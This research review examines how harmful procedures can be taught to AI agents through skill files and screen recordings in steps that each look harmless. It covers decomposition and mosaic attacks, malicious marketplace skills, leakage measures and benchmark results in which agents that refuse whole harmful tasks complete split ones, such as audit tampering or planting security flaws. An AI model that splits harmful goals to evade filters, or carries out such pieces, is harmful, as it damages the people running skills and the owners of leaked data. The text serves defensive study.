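# Detecting harmful procedures taught to AI agents in steps that each look harmless

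## What does it mean to teach an agent a procedure?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads a request, chooses an action, carries it out through a tool, reads the result and chooses again. The tools are ordinary programs such as a file system, a web browser or an email account. Each action, such as opening a file or sending a message, is called a tool call. Many office tasks take dozens of tool calls in the right order, and a short request seldom contains that order. *Work2Skill* (2026), a study of how agents can learn from screen recordings, gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to submit a reimbursement without saying which internal portal to use, which receipts to attach or what to check first.

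People can teach an agent knowledge it lacks. An instructor gives the agent a demonstration, which is an example of the task being done, either described in words or recorded on a screen. The agent turns the demonstration into a procedure, an ordered set of steps that it can store and reuse. It may later run the procedure for the instructor or for someone else. Running it for someone else creates a safety problem, and so does the instructor's freedom to choose the steps, because a malicious instructor can teach a procedure that does damage even though each step looks harmless.

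### What the agent stores

Most current products store a procedure as a skill, a package in a format that Anthropic introduced in October 2025 and released as an open standard that December. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that several dozen agent products now read the format, including OpenAI's Codex. The Agent Skills *Specification* requires only a folder containing a text file named SKILL.md, which opens with a short header giving a name and a description. The rest of the file contains instructions in ordinary prose, with no restrictions on their form. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and templates.

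Agents load this material in three stages. At start-up, an agent reads only the name and description of each installed skill, which take up about 100 tokens (word fragments) per skill. When a request seems to match a description, the agent loads the full instructions, and it opens the other files only if the task calls for them. Li and colleagues point out that when the instructions direct the agent to run a bundled script, the agent receives the script's output but never reads its code. They add that nothing in the format ensures that the instructions match the description. An author can list the tools a skill needs in an optional header field, but the standard doesn't require anyone to enforce the list. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, applies it, while Anthropic's kit for building agents ignores it.

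Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, give a more abstract definition that covers other formats too, writing a skill as S = (C, π, T, R). C tests whether the skill applies, given the agent's observations and current goal. The policy π selects the next action from the observations and the history so far. T determines when the skill has finished, and R is its interface, which consists of its name, inputs and outputs. A tool, by contrast, is a single operation with no decisions inside it, and a plan serves one task and is not kept. The definition allows π to select another skill as well as a basic action, which matters for safety because the behaviour of one skill may then depend on what else the agent has installed.

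### One demonstration, from recording to reuse

OpenAI added Record & Replay to its Codex app on 18 June 2026, according to Daniel Vaughan's *Record and Replay* (2026). Anthropic added Record a Skill to the Cowork section of its Claude desktop app on 21 July. Both let people create a skill by doing a task on a Mac while the software records it.

OpenAI's *Record & Replay* documentation describes how a user can teach Codex a procedure by demonstrating it. For example, an employee who files the same kind of expense report every month chooses to record a skill, adds any context that might help, grants permission and files the report as usual. Codex observes her actions and the window contents until she stops the recording. It then drafts a skill that covers when to use the workflow, what inputs it needs, which steps to follow and how to verify the result. She can ask for changes. OpenAI's launch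 announcement, *Introducing Record & Replay*, calls the result an "inspectable, editable skill", but the documentation doesn't mention any point at which she must approve or discard the draft.

The next month she opens a new conversation, asks Codex to use the skill and supplies the values that have changed, such as the receipt and date. Codex treats the skill as context rather than replaying her clicks. It completes the task with whatever tools are available, which might include screen control, a browser or a plug-in. Its tool calls can therefore differ from the actions she recorded, so someone who watched the recording would not know exactly what the agent would do.

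Anthropic's version records more and asks the user to approve the result. According to Anthropic's *How to create custom skills*, the user sends Claude a video of her screen, along with her clicks, typing and voice, for up to about ten minutes. Anthropic encourages her to narrate because the screen can't show her reasons, such as why she skips a step. Claude then proposes a skill on a card, which she can save or dismiss. If the recording overlaps with a skill she already has, Claude proposes a change to that skill instead. She can expand the card to read the full text, but doesn't have to.

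After that, Anthropic doesn't retain the video or audio, but a set of screenshots stays in the task where Claude built the skill until the user deletes that task. She can edit and share the skill like any other. She can run it by typing a slash command, as the Chinese financial outlet 华尔街见闻 found when it tried the feature for *Claude重磅上新*. Claude may also invoke the skill without a command, since it uses the descriptions of installed skills to determine when to invoke one. A colleague who receives the skill from her can read its text but can't watch the recording of how she made it.

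*Work2Skill* describes in detail one way for a model to turn a recording into written instructions. A recorder lines up the screen video with mouse and keyboard events and, where it can, with the accessibility tree, the machine-readable list of buttons and fields that screen readers use. In the larger of the study's two task sets, demonstrations last 80 seconds and contain about 35 actions on average. A model reads the log, opens specific images or parts of the video when something is unclear, and writes a SKILL.md file. The model is told to replace values specific to the demonstration with general descriptions, and to keep the selection rules, calculations, dependencies between steps, stopping conditions and signs of completion. A second agent then works from the text alone.

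Skills made this way raised four models' mean scores by between 4.67 and 10.54 points out of 100 on a benchmark of personal office tasks, and by between 3.11 and 7.50 points on a set of general computer tasks. But each stored skill is a model's interpretation of what a person did, and nobody runs the skill before the model finishes it. The automatic check at the end of drafting covers only the structure of the output and whether the model used its tools as required, not whether the skill is correct.

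Replacing particular values with general descriptions matters when inspecting a skill for harm, because the same instruction can be harmless with one file or recipient and damaging with another. For example, "Attach the March hotel receipt" might become "attach the receipt for the trip", which leaves the trip and the receipt unspecified.

### Earlier attempts

Since the mid-1980s, researchers have wanted to program computers by showing them what to do. Daniel Vaughan recounts that early macro recorders repeated a person's clicks exactly and failed as soon as a dialogue box moved a few pixels.

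A second line of work, called interactive task learning after a 2017 paper by John Laird and colleagues, relied on conversation. *Teaching Agents Through Correction* (Appelgren, 2019) describes the field's aim as teaching an agent what an unfamiliar task requires, rather than improving its performance on a known one. Instructo-Soar (1993) learned tasks from instructions in language. PLOW (2007) learned web-browser tasks such as finding a hotel near a given address. The CoBot service robot (2014) learned office procedures with loops and conditions, and its instructor could correct them afterwards. Some systems took spoken instructions, including one from 2017 by Matthias Scheutz and colleagues that learned new objects and actions. Others, including Rosie, took typed messages.

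Rosie was hard to teach because it understood only a restricted subset of English, so its teachers had to learn what they could say to it. *VAL* (Lawley and MacLellan, 2024) addressed this with GPT models. The system breaks an instruction into steps, matches each step to a known action and asks the user to explain any it can't match, repeating this until every step is reduced to basic moves. A user who has taught it to cook an onion in a video game should then be able to ask it to cook a tomato without explaining again. The language model only translates instructions and plays no part when VAL carries out a learned task, so a user who reads the stored task sees the moves the system will make. With a SKILL.md file, a language model usually writes the procedure and always interprets it later. This is much more flexible, but reading the file no longer guarantees that a user sees what the agent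 will do.

### Learning a goal and learning only the steps

The older research also distinguished between learning what a task is meant to achieve and learning only the sequence of actions, a distinction that newer products tend to blur. Mininger and Laird (2018), in *Interactively Learning a Blend of Goal-Based and Procedural Tasks*, taught Rosie both ways. In one lesson, the instructor told the robot to discard a soda can and said the goal was for the soda to be in the garbage. The robot needed one further instruction, to pick up the can, and worked out the rest by searching for actions that would lead to the goal. If the bin is out of sight next time, the robot can work out that it needs to look for it.

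Patrolling a building or leading a tour has no such end state, because nothing in the world has changed when the robot finishes. For these tasks, Rosie stored the steps in order and repeated them. Its learning procedure worked backwards from the final step, simulating each step's effect and searching for a route from there to the goal. If it found one, it learned a general rule about when to take that step. If there was no goal, or if it lacked the knowledge to explain why the step helped, it stored only the instruction to perform the step, so a task of N unexplained steps became a list of N instructions.

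An agent given only a list of steps, with no stated purpose, can follow it perfectly but has trouble adapting when something goes wrong, which was Mininger and Laird's concern. It also can't check whether an odd-looking step fits the purpose, which is the concern here.

But a goal helps less than one might hope. Rosie could not model all the side effects of its actions, so it recorded only the effects the instructor intended for a task. It also could not represent tasks that consist of preventing something or keeping a condition true, and many safety rules have that form. A goal such as "the expense report is filed" can be genuinely met whether or not something else happened along the way. A SKILL.md file usually contains both a purpose and steps, but the same author supplies both, so the stated purpose is weak evidence about the steps when the author is the suspect.

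### Whom the instructor means to harm

Malicious instructors come in two kinds, and a defence against one can be worthless against the other.

Some instructors want to use their own agent against outsiders. *SecureWebArena* (2025), a set of security tests for web agents, treats malicious users as a separate threat. Such a user controls the goal that the agent receives but cannot alter the websites or the model. A malicious instructor will approve every step, and showing him the draft of a skill before he saves it protects nobody, since he knows what he taught. Protection has to come from the agent, which can decline, or from the company that runs the service.

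Other instructors want to harm the person who runs the skill. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) describes an attacker who writes a skill, distributes it through a marketplace or community, and then needs to do nothing more. The harmful content takes effect when somebody's agent invokes the skill, using authority that person gave the agent for other reasons. When a program with legitimate powers acts on behalf of someone who has none, security researchers call it the confused deputy problem, after a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. The attacker doesn't have to break into anything, because the agent can already read the files and send the messages. Here the user is on the defender's side and would reject the skill if she understood it, so a readable draft and a reliable record of who wrote it are useful.

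The cases can overlap. An employee might run a shared skill in good faith and harm a customer. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), which examines coding agents that control robots, includes a category for users who have a legitimate aim and don't realise that their instruction will cause harm. Under its scheme, the agent should identify the risk for these users and refuse users who want the harm. An agent may be unable to tell from a skill's text alone which kind of user it is working for.

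### Teaching time and execution time

Teaching time runs from the moment an agent or a platform receives a demonstration or a skill until someone stores, installs or shares the result. Execution time is when the agent carries out the procedure with real inputs. Li and colleagues divide a skill's life into creation, distribution, deployment (when a user installs it) and execution; the first three belong to teaching time. Teaching time may last a few minutes for an employee who records a task for herself, or months for a skill on a public marketplace, where many people may handle it.

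The boundary is not always clear, because authors revise skills. A revised skill is distributed again, but people who installed the old version may have given an approval that still applies. As Li and colleagues describe the standard, a user's one-time approval of a skill covers every later session and is tied to the skill's identity, not to a particular version of its text. The approval therefore still applies after the text changes, no matter who changes it.

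When a procedure is being taught, a reviewer or scanner can read all of it before any step runs, but can't see the input values it will run on and often doesn't know which other skills will run alongside it. Those values are available during execution, but by then the harm may already have begun.

### Two skills that are safe apart

Whether a skill is safe can depend on what else is installed. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user installs two skills. Skill A is a research assistant that reads local files but has no network access. Skill B is a helper that communicates with online services but cannot read files. Suppose a safety policy forbids any skill that can do both, since the combination opens a way to leak data. If Cap(X) is the set of things that X can do, then Cap(A) = {read files} and Cap(B) = {send over the network}, so each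 skill passes. But an agent with both installed can do everything in Cap(A) ∪ Cap(B), which is the combination the policy forbids.

The same rule gives a different answer because Wang and colleagues apply it to the installed set instead of to one skill at a time. Harm that a combination of steps or skills causes, but none of them causes alone, is called compositional harm. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the example's limits. "Safe" means only that a skill matches none of the ten forbidden combinations on their list. They also assume that all installed skills share one environment, which some products prevent by isolating skills or asking for confirmation. An open route leads to a leak only if something prompts the agent to take it and the model complies.

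Neither author in this example need have intended harm, but a malicious instructor could teach a single procedure that uses both skills. A check that examined each step separately would find a file being read and, later, data being sent over the network, which agents routinely do for good reasons. The victim is whoever owns the files. That may be the person running the procedure or, if she taught it herself, her employer or a client who never used the agent. The steps look the same in both cases.

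## Why can harmless-looking steps add up to harm?

In the example from Wang and colleagues, one skill reads files, another sends data, and nobody planned the combination. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define the deliberate version, a decomposition attack. A user has a harmful intent h and splits it into k smaller requests, q₁ to q_k, which together satisfy two conditions:

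⋃ᵢ qᵢ ⊨ h, and for every i from 1 to k, qᵢ ⊭ h.

Here h is one intent in H, the set of all harmful or disallowed intents, and qᵢ is the i-th request. The sign ⋃ combines all the requests. In logic ⊨ usually means "entails", but here it means "can accomplish", and ⊭ means "can't accomplish". The formula means that the requests can bring about the harm together, though no single request can.

The formula also applies to a taught procedure, with steps in place of requests. However, the attacker in Pramod and colleagues' version is always the user, while a taught procedure may be run by someone else long after the instructor who wrote it has left.

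The definition excludes harm by any single step but allows harm by two steps out of seven, so a check that reads neighbouring steps in pairs would catch some attacks and miss others. The definition also pools the requests without recording their order, which can decide whether a procedure does damage. For example, backing up a folder and then deleting it is routine, but deleting it first loses the data. The definition concerns what the requests can accomplish, not how a filter labels them. Pramod and colleagues treat getting each request past a monitor as a further aim that an attacker can pursue.

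### Two secure machines that leak when connected

Computer security researchers encountered this problem in the 1980s, when they were designing machines to hold both secret and unclassified data. In *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, McCullough (1988) found that a system built from secure parts can be insecure.

The property was non-interference. The original version, by Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer, requires that an uncleared user see the same outputs even if every secret input is deleted from a run. This works only for machines whose inputs fully determine their outputs. For other machines, researchers used a related requirement, that what the uncleared user sees must never let her rule out any possible sequence of secret inputs.

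*Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), a report that McCullough co-wrote, describes two machines that each meet this second requirement but fail it as a pair. Machine A receives secret messages and also sends them at unpredictable times. At some point it issues the public word "stop", then outputs "odd" or "even" according to how many secret messages it received and sent before stopping. An uncleared user who sees "odd" learns nothing about the secret inputs, because A might have sent one extra message and changed the result. Machine B works the same way, except that it receives "stop" from outside instead of issuing it.

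When the two machines are connected, each one's secret messages go to the other, and A's "stop" goes to B. Let s be the number of secret messages they exchange before stopping, a the number that A receives from outside, and b the number that B receives from outside. A counts s + a and B counts s + b, so the difference is a − b, whatever s is. If one machine outputs "odd" and the other "even", a − b must be odd, so a and b can't both be zero, and the uncleared user learns that somebody outside sent a secret message. Each machine's own messages hid its inputs before the machines were connected, but they no longer do because both machines now count the same ones.

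This leak is tiny, but Brackin and colleagues add that it isn't difficult to combine several slightly leaky systems into a very leaky one.

Checking the parts separately can still be enough if the check demands more of each part. Machine B's weakness is visible even when B is examined alone, because a secret message arriving just before "stop" changes how B responds to "stop". McCullough proposed a stricter property, restrictiveness, which forbids secret inputs from altering anything inside a machine that affects its later public behaviour. In *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, McCullough (1990) showed that machines with this property keep it when connected.

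How the machines are connected also matters. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that non-interference survives connection if there is no feedback, meaning that nothing one machine sends can come back to it through the other. In *How and why feedback composition fails*, Zakinthinos and Lee (1996) proved that feedback is the only kind of connection that can break a generalised form of non-interference.

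*A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) explains why such properties are hard to check. They are properties of the whole set of runs a system could produce, not of any single run. Machine A is secure only because it could have sent a message that it didn't send. Without that option it would leak, even though the secure machine could have produced every one of the remaining runs.

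It is uncertain how much of this applies to agents. The theorems assume that every input and output has a security label, and a skill written in prose has none. But an agent reads the result of each tool call before choosing the next, so outputs constantly return as inputs, and the older guarantees fail in systems with feedback.

### The file reader and the sender, as sets

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a similar result about capabilities, the things a system is able to do. Each rule in the model lists some capabilities and what they jointly make possible. The closure of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), is the set produced by repeatedly adding to A whatever the rules allow until nothing new appears. A is safe when its closure contains nothing from the set of forbidden capabilities F, written cl(A) ∩ F = ∅.

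For the two skills in the running example, let r be the ability to read files, n the ability to send data over the network, and x the ability to carry the contents of files out of the computer. There is one rule, {r, n} → x, and F = {x}. Then:

- cl({r}) = {r}, so the research assistant is safe.
- cl({n}) = {n}, so the online helper is safe.
- cl({r, n}) = {r, n, x}, so the two together are unsafe.

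Spera's theorem is that two sets can each be safe while their union is not, and an example this small is enough to prove it. Spera calls the counterexample deliberately minimal and concedes that the phenomenon isn't new. Logicians knew it from systems of if-then rules, and security researchers have for decades studied attackers who combine privileges.

The proof also shows that checking skills one at a time would be sufficient if every rule needed only one capability, because anything reachable from the union would already be reachable from one of the two sets. The problem arises only because some rules need several capabilities together. A platform could also avoid the problem by refusing every skill that can read files. No combination of the remaining skills would then reach x, so nobody would have to check combinations. Like restrictiveness, this approach places a stricter requirement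 on each part, and the user would lose her research assistant.

Computing the closure finds indirect routes that comparing a set with a list of forbidden pairs would miss. Suppose another skill can run programs (p), and a program can open a network connection, which gives a second rule, {p} → n. The set {r, p} doesn't contain n, but the closure adds n at the first pass and x at the second.

But the model doesn't represent data or the order of events. Once r and n are both present, x is reachable whether or not anyone sends a file. An employee who files expenses needs an agent that can read receipts and upload them, so her ordinary setup is unsafe under this rule. A platform that enforced the rule would have to turn her away or make an exception. The theorem is therefore a good reason not to certify skills one at a time, but it offers little help in telling a harmful expense procedure from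 an honest one when both use the same two abilities.

Spera also reports that 42.6 per cent of 900 recorded tasks, drawn from two public collections in which agents use several tools, contain at least one step that needs several capabilities at once. The figure counts tasks with these "and" rules, nearly all of which may be innocent, so it doesn't measure how common harmful combinations are. Spera gives the example of an agent that needs both a price and a visa check to book a flight. An automated rule identified the dependencies, people labelled about a tenth of the tasks as a check, and a planned replication on two more collections was still pending. Spera works at Minerva CQ and has a provisional patent on the method. Wang and colleagues, who use the framework, call the theorem an existence proof and note that it doesn't predict how often real collections of skills contain such combinations.

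### Pieces that the filter never sees together

Language models have filters too, and they judge text. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, consider any filter that sorts a model's inputs or outputs into permissible and impermissible. They write an impermissible text w as

w = S({e₁, …, eₙ}),

where each eᵢ is a piece that the filter permits and S is the structure, meaning the knowledge of how the pieces fit together. A user who knows S can ask for the pieces in separate conversations and assemble w herself. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt. The filter can judge every piece correctly and still fail, because it has access neither to S nor to the other conversations. They point out that Isaac Asimov used the same loophole in fiction, where robots that may not harm people each carry out an innocent-looking part of a poisoning.

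They also concede that the user must already know S and which pieces to request. For example, every text consists of letters, and any useful filter permits letters, but a user who doesn't know the text can't spell it out. The argument is strongest when the pieces are hard to make but easy to assemble.

A person assembling a mosaic can keep the structure, S, in her head, but someone teaching an agent has to put most of it into the procedure, or the agent won't know what to do. A reviewer with the whole file can therefore see most of the structure, which the filter in this argument can't, but still can't see the inputs or the other installed skills.

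The agent also combines the results of the steps as it works through a stored procedure. The paper's two versions differ on whether a tool can turn permissible outputs into impermissible behaviour in this way. The 2023 version suggests that a tool such as an email program might, while the revised version, *Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), suggests that it might not. An email program only sends what it receives, which favours the revision, but the earlier wording fits an agent following a stored procedure.

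### How much do safe answers give away?

Sorting answers into two bins also conceals how partial information builds up. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose to measure what somebody can infer from a model's answers, whether or not any single answer breaks a rule. Take a harmful question with one correct answer. Let p₀ be the probability that the adversary gives to that answer before talking to the model, and p₁ the probability afterwards. The leakage is

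p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀).

Using natural logarithms, an adversary whose confidence in the right answer rises from 0.1 to 0.9 gains 0.9 × log 9, or about 1.98. A rise from 0.001 to 0.009 is also ninefold, but the gain is only about 0.02 because the logarithm is multiplied by p₁. The formula includes this factor because an adversary who still thinks the right answer very unlikely hasn't learned much of use.

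Glukhov and colleagues applied the measure to multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge of biology and chemistry. They chose questions that a guard model labelled unsafe and used the same guard model to filter the target model's inputs and outputs. A smaller attacking model either asked a series of subquestions or used a known automated jailbreak to seek a direct answer to the original question. On biology, subquestions leaked 0.95 on average against 0.43 for the jailbreak with one attacking model, and 0.59 against 0.28 with another. On chemistry, the figures were 0.48 against 0.32, a gap that could be due to chance, and 0.38 against 0.16. With either attacker, the subquestions triggered the filter less often than the jailbreak. The absolute figures mean little now, because the attackers were small models from 2024 and choosing the right option in a test is very different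 from causing harm. The comparison still matters because the approach that avoided asking for anything forbidden extracted more information from the model.

A natural response is to cap the leakage of each answer. Suppose a provider guarantees that no single answer leaks more than ε on average. Glukhov and colleagues prove that over k questions, asked in separate conversations, the total is at most

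kε + D,

where D adds up how strongly each answer depends on the earlier ones, given what the adversary believed at the start. When D is zero, twenty answers with a cap of 0.05 can leak at most 1 between them. That is a useful guarantee, and it shows that a check on single answers can bound the total under the right conditions.

But D can be large. Suppose the secret is a digit. One answer is a random digit, and the other is the last digit of the sum of the secret and that random digit. Neither answer alone reveals anything about the secret, so ε can be zero, but subtracting the first from the second, modulo 10, gives the secret. McCullough's two machines leak through much the same subtraction. A provider who knows only the cap on each answer, and not how the answers depend on each other, can't put a limit on the total.

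Caps also make the model less useful to honest users. In the simplest mechanism that Glukhov and colleagues analyse, the model gives its real answer with probability t and an empty one otherwise, where t is the cap, ε, divided by the largest leak any one question could cause. If the largest leak is 2 and the cap is 0.1, users get a real answer one time in twenty and lose 95 per cent of the value wherever the provider applies the mechanism. A more general bound in the same paper allows answers to stay useful when what the honest user wants to know has little to do with the harmful question, so the loss falls mostly on knowledge that serves both purposes.

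The paper draws a parallel with privacy research, where removing names from data sets failed to protect people because combinations of ordinary attributes still identified them. Researchers then developed differential privacy, which adds enough noise that no one person's data can noticeably change what is released. To do this, they had to define what they were protecting. Using the leakage measure likewise requires somebody to specify the harmful question, its answer and what the adversary already believes. The measure also covers only knowledge, so it doesn't capture the damage done by a procedure that pays a false invoice without anyone learning anything from it.

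### Is checking the whole any easier?

*LLM Censorship* argues that examining the whole procedure, rather than its parts, can't be reliable either. The argument is based on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. A program's behaviour here means the set of inputs it accepts. For any set of permissible behaviours that includes the behaviour of some programs but not others, the theorem shows that no algorithm can read the text of an arbitrary program and always determine correctly whether its behaviour is permissible, so the question is called undecidable. Skills can contain scripts, which are programs, so a scanner that is right about every conceivable skill seems impossible.

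The theorem matters less in practice than that suggests. It applies to idealised machines with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues grant that it doesn't technically hold for real computers with bounded inputs, but they point to virus detection as evidence that judging what real programs do is still hard. The 2024 version adds that attackers may be unable to find the undecidable cases reliably, so insisting on verification may be too conservative.

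Rice's theorem rules out only a checker that always answers and is never wrong. A checker that rejects every program it can't settle can avoid approving harmful ones, though it will also reject some harmless ones. How many harmless programs it rejects has to be measured. The theorem also gives no reason to check scripts separately rather than together, since it applies to a single script as much as to ten combined.

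Checking a whole set of capabilities is quick. Spera's method for computing a closure takes time proportional to n + mk, where n is the number of capabilities, m the number of rules and k the largest number of ingredients or results in a rule. The platform can run the method again after a user installs another skill.

Spera does claim that a related problem, recognising a minimal unsafe set, is coNP-complete, which would mean that nobody knows a fast method for it. A set is minimal unsafe if it is unsafe but becomes safe when any one member is removed, as {r, n} does. The claim can't be right unless P = NP, because Spera's own closure method solves the problem quickly, by computing the closure of the whole set and then the closure with each member left out in turn. Listing every minimal unsafe set in advance can take very long, since there may be exponentially many, but checking one user's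 installed skills doesn't require the list.

Glukhov and colleagues describe a provider who restricts a model to pre-approved inputs and outputs, then verifies every combination up to some length. They warn that the number of combinations could make this impractical. Fifty approved steps can form 50⁷, or about 780 billion, seven-step procedures, but a reviewer who receives one procedure has to check only that one.

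The reviewer does need a description of the harm. The closure method found x because somebody had written down x and the rule that leads to it. Pramod and colleagues argue that nobody can know H, the set of harmful intents, in advance, so any list of rules that stands in for it is incomplete. A checker can examine an entire procedure and still pass it if its harm is missing from the list.

Brackin and colleagues remark that it may be impossible to tell by inspection whether a program is malicious, and that designers of older secure systems therefore tried to make them stay secure even with malicious programs running inside them. Under the Bell-LaPadula model, a standard set of rules from the 1970s, an untrusted program may read only data at or below its own security level and write only at or above it. The program therefore can't pass secrets down to an uncleared user, and nobody has to guess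 what its author intended.

The rules had to exempt some programs, such as file servers, which handle data at every level, and the model included no standard for judging whether those programs were safe. An expense procedure would need a similar exemption, because its purpose is to take private documents and send them to somebody else, and a malicious instructor would want to use exactly those steps.

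## Do agents notice a harmful task that arrives in pieces?

A filter that labels one message at a time can't detect the purpose of a series of messages. An agent might, because its language model has some ability to infer a purpose from a set of requests. Researchers have mostly tested this by giving agents the same harmful tasks both whole and in pieces, and comparing how often they refuse.

The first experiments used models that only produced text and images. Glukhov and colleagues argued in 2023 that a user could assemble forbidden output from permitted pieces. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested a variant in which the adversary has two models, a capable one that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one that usually complies but often lacks the skill. In one test, the adversary wanted working programs that contained a deliberate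 security flaw. Across 300 combinations of program and flaw, Llama 2 70B alone succeeded in 2 per cent of cases and Claude 3 Opus alone in none, but the two together succeeded in 43 per cent. Splitting the task and giving every part to the same model barely helped (3.3 per cent for Llama, still zero for Opus), so the gain came from combining models. Some pairs gained much less, such as Mixtral 8x7B and Opus, which succeeded in 31 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent for Mixtral alone.

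The weak model in that experiment still received an openly harmful request. In the agent benchmarks that followed, a single agent carries out every step, and every request is supposed to look harmless.

### The same task, whole and split

Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, introduced DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks for agents working in a simulated company with a database, a code repository, file storage and a chat system. They cite real incidents as motivation, including an espionage campaign in November 2025 that used Anthropic's coding agent. Each task had to meet four criteria:

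- The whole task is harmful in itself.
- It requires several steps that depend on one another.
- No single subtask is a harmful instruction, but completing all of them achieves the harm.
- The whole task is too difficult for a weak model that has no safety training.

The last criterion excludes tasks that an attacker would have no reason to split because a cheap, compliant model could do the whole task. Financial crime and tampering with audit records make up nearly half of the set. Tasks split into six subtasks on average.

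To test the third criterion, Kothamasu and colleagues showed each of the 1,522 subtasks separately to three guard models, which are trained to label a message or action as safe or unsafe. On average, the guard models labelled between 96.5 and 97.3 per cent of the subtasks harmless. If each subtask has a 3 per cent chance of looking suspicious, independently of the others, about 17 per cent of six-part tasks will contain at least one suspicious-looking subtask. Agents may therefore have refused some split tasks because a single subtask looked suspicious, without recognising that the whole task was harmful.

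Each agent received every task in two forms. In the whole form, one request stated the harmful goal without listing the steps. In the split form, the agent received the subtasks one at a time. The researchers cleared the conversation between subtasks, so these were connected only through the changes that earlier ones had made in the company's systems. Declining any one subtask counted as refusing the task. An attack counted as successful only if it passed every check on the outcome. Three quarters of these checks used fixed rules, and GPT-4o helped judge the rest.

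| Agent | Refused, whole | Refused, split | Full success, whole | Full success, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

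Six of the seven agents refused nearly all the tasks when they were given whole but few when they were split. The seventh, Qwen3-Coder-30B, is a small open-weight model that refused less than a quarter of the tasks even when the harm was stated outright, so the harm it did on split tasks is weak evidence about the effect of splitting. The same doubt applies to *AgentHazard* (2026), a larger benchmark whose 2,653 cases each pair a harmful objective with steps that are legitimate on their own. Its headline attack success rate, 73.63 per cent, is for Claude Code running on a Qwen3-Coder model.

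Agents that failed to finish a split task usually failed through lack of skill, not caution. Depending on the agent, 67.9 to 97.2 per cent of these failures came from mistakes such as a malformed command, a wrong value or a search that never found the right table. In 57 per cent of the GPT-5-mini failures caused by these mistakes, the first mistake came in the last third of the subtasks. An agent that was no more cautious but made fewer mistakes would complete more of the attacks. However, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol succeeded less often than the small models from the same companies. They refused somewhat more, and Kothamasu and colleagues, who read the transcripts, attribute the remaining failures to overthinking.

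As a control for the fourth criterion, the researchers gave the whole tasks to a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals removed. It refused nothing, completed no task and passed 5.9 per cent of the individual checks, so an attacker needs a capable agent as well as a willing one. But an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 is a weak comparison. Qwen3-Coder-30B completed 15.7 per cent of the whole tasks with its refusals intact, and an attacker who removed the refusals from a stronger open model might not need to split the task. Removing refusals doesn't help an instructor who wants to harm the person running a skill, because that person chooses the agent.

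The subtasks leave out the harmful goal that the whole request states, and the agent loses its memory between subtasks. Either difference could explain the fall in refusals. A malicious instructor would probably leave out the harmful goal but put all the steps in one file, and DecompBench doesn't include that condition.

### Does remembering the earlier pieces help?

*Unsafer in Many Turns* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that could remember the earlier steps. Its benchmark, MT-AgentRisk, contains 365 harmful tasks that use a browser, a terminal, a file system, a database or a notes application. A language model split each task from a single message into two to seven messages in one continuous conversation. Across six models, splitting the tasks raised the attack success rate by 16 percentage points on average. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the largest rise, from 45 to 72 per cent. DeepSeek-v3.2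 had the smallest, 8.8 points, but its rate was already high with single messages and ended at 89 per cent. GPT-5.2 was the most resistant but still carried out 51 per cent of the attacks.

These agents could look back at every earlier message, so forgetting can't explain the rise. It is less clear how much of the rise is due to splitting, because only 30 per cent of the rewritten tasks divide the harmful task into parts. The others keep it intact and disguise it. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the two kinds succeeded about equally often, at 69 and 73 per cent. An agent in a conversation also learns about later requests only when they arrive, and by then it may have done something it can't undo.

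Kothamasu and colleagues also ran three of their agents on MT-AgentRisk. The agents refused between 20 and 55 per cent of the single-message tasks and between 7 and 24 per cent of the rewritten ones. Except for Qwen's, their refusal rates fell much less than they had on DecompBench. Kothamasu and colleagues suggest that the subtasks in their own benchmark reveal less about the harmful goal. The whole tasks in MT-AgentRisk also seem less blatantly harmful, so the comparison can't show what memory contributes.

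### Tickets from a colleague

A third benchmark, *MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026), varies memory while keeping the task the same, and it has the attacker who most resembles a malicious instructor. It gives coding agents work tickets, the short written requests software teams use to assign jobs. The victim is the agent's owner, and the attacker is someone who can write tickets, such as a dishonest employee, and who never tells the agent about any harmful purpose.

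The benchmark has 199 chains of three tickets, spread over ten web applications. Each ticket looks like routine engineering. In each chain's reference solution, the application stays secure through the first two tickets and becomes exploitable after the third. A program checks whether an agent has created the flaw by attacking the running application and recording whether the attack works, without relying on a model's output. Steinberg and Gal repeated 100 of the successful attacks by hand and confirmed all of them.

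Across nine agents, the share of ticket chains that led to exploitable code ranged from 53.3 per cent (Claude Opus 4.6) to 85.9 per cent (GPT-5.3). Agents refused only twice, both times on the same chain. The researchers had selected chains that were plausible and worked reliably, about half of some 400 candidates, so these rates don't indicate how often ordinary tickets combine to create a security hole.

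Four of the agents also received the complete change as a single prompt. The share of exploitable results then fell to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1.9 per cent for Opus 4.6, 9.3 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 20.4 per cent for GPT-5.3. The Claude models mostly refused, while the GPT models mostly wrote a secure version of the change, a protection that a refusal rate doesn't measure. Neither protection worked when the work was split into tickets.

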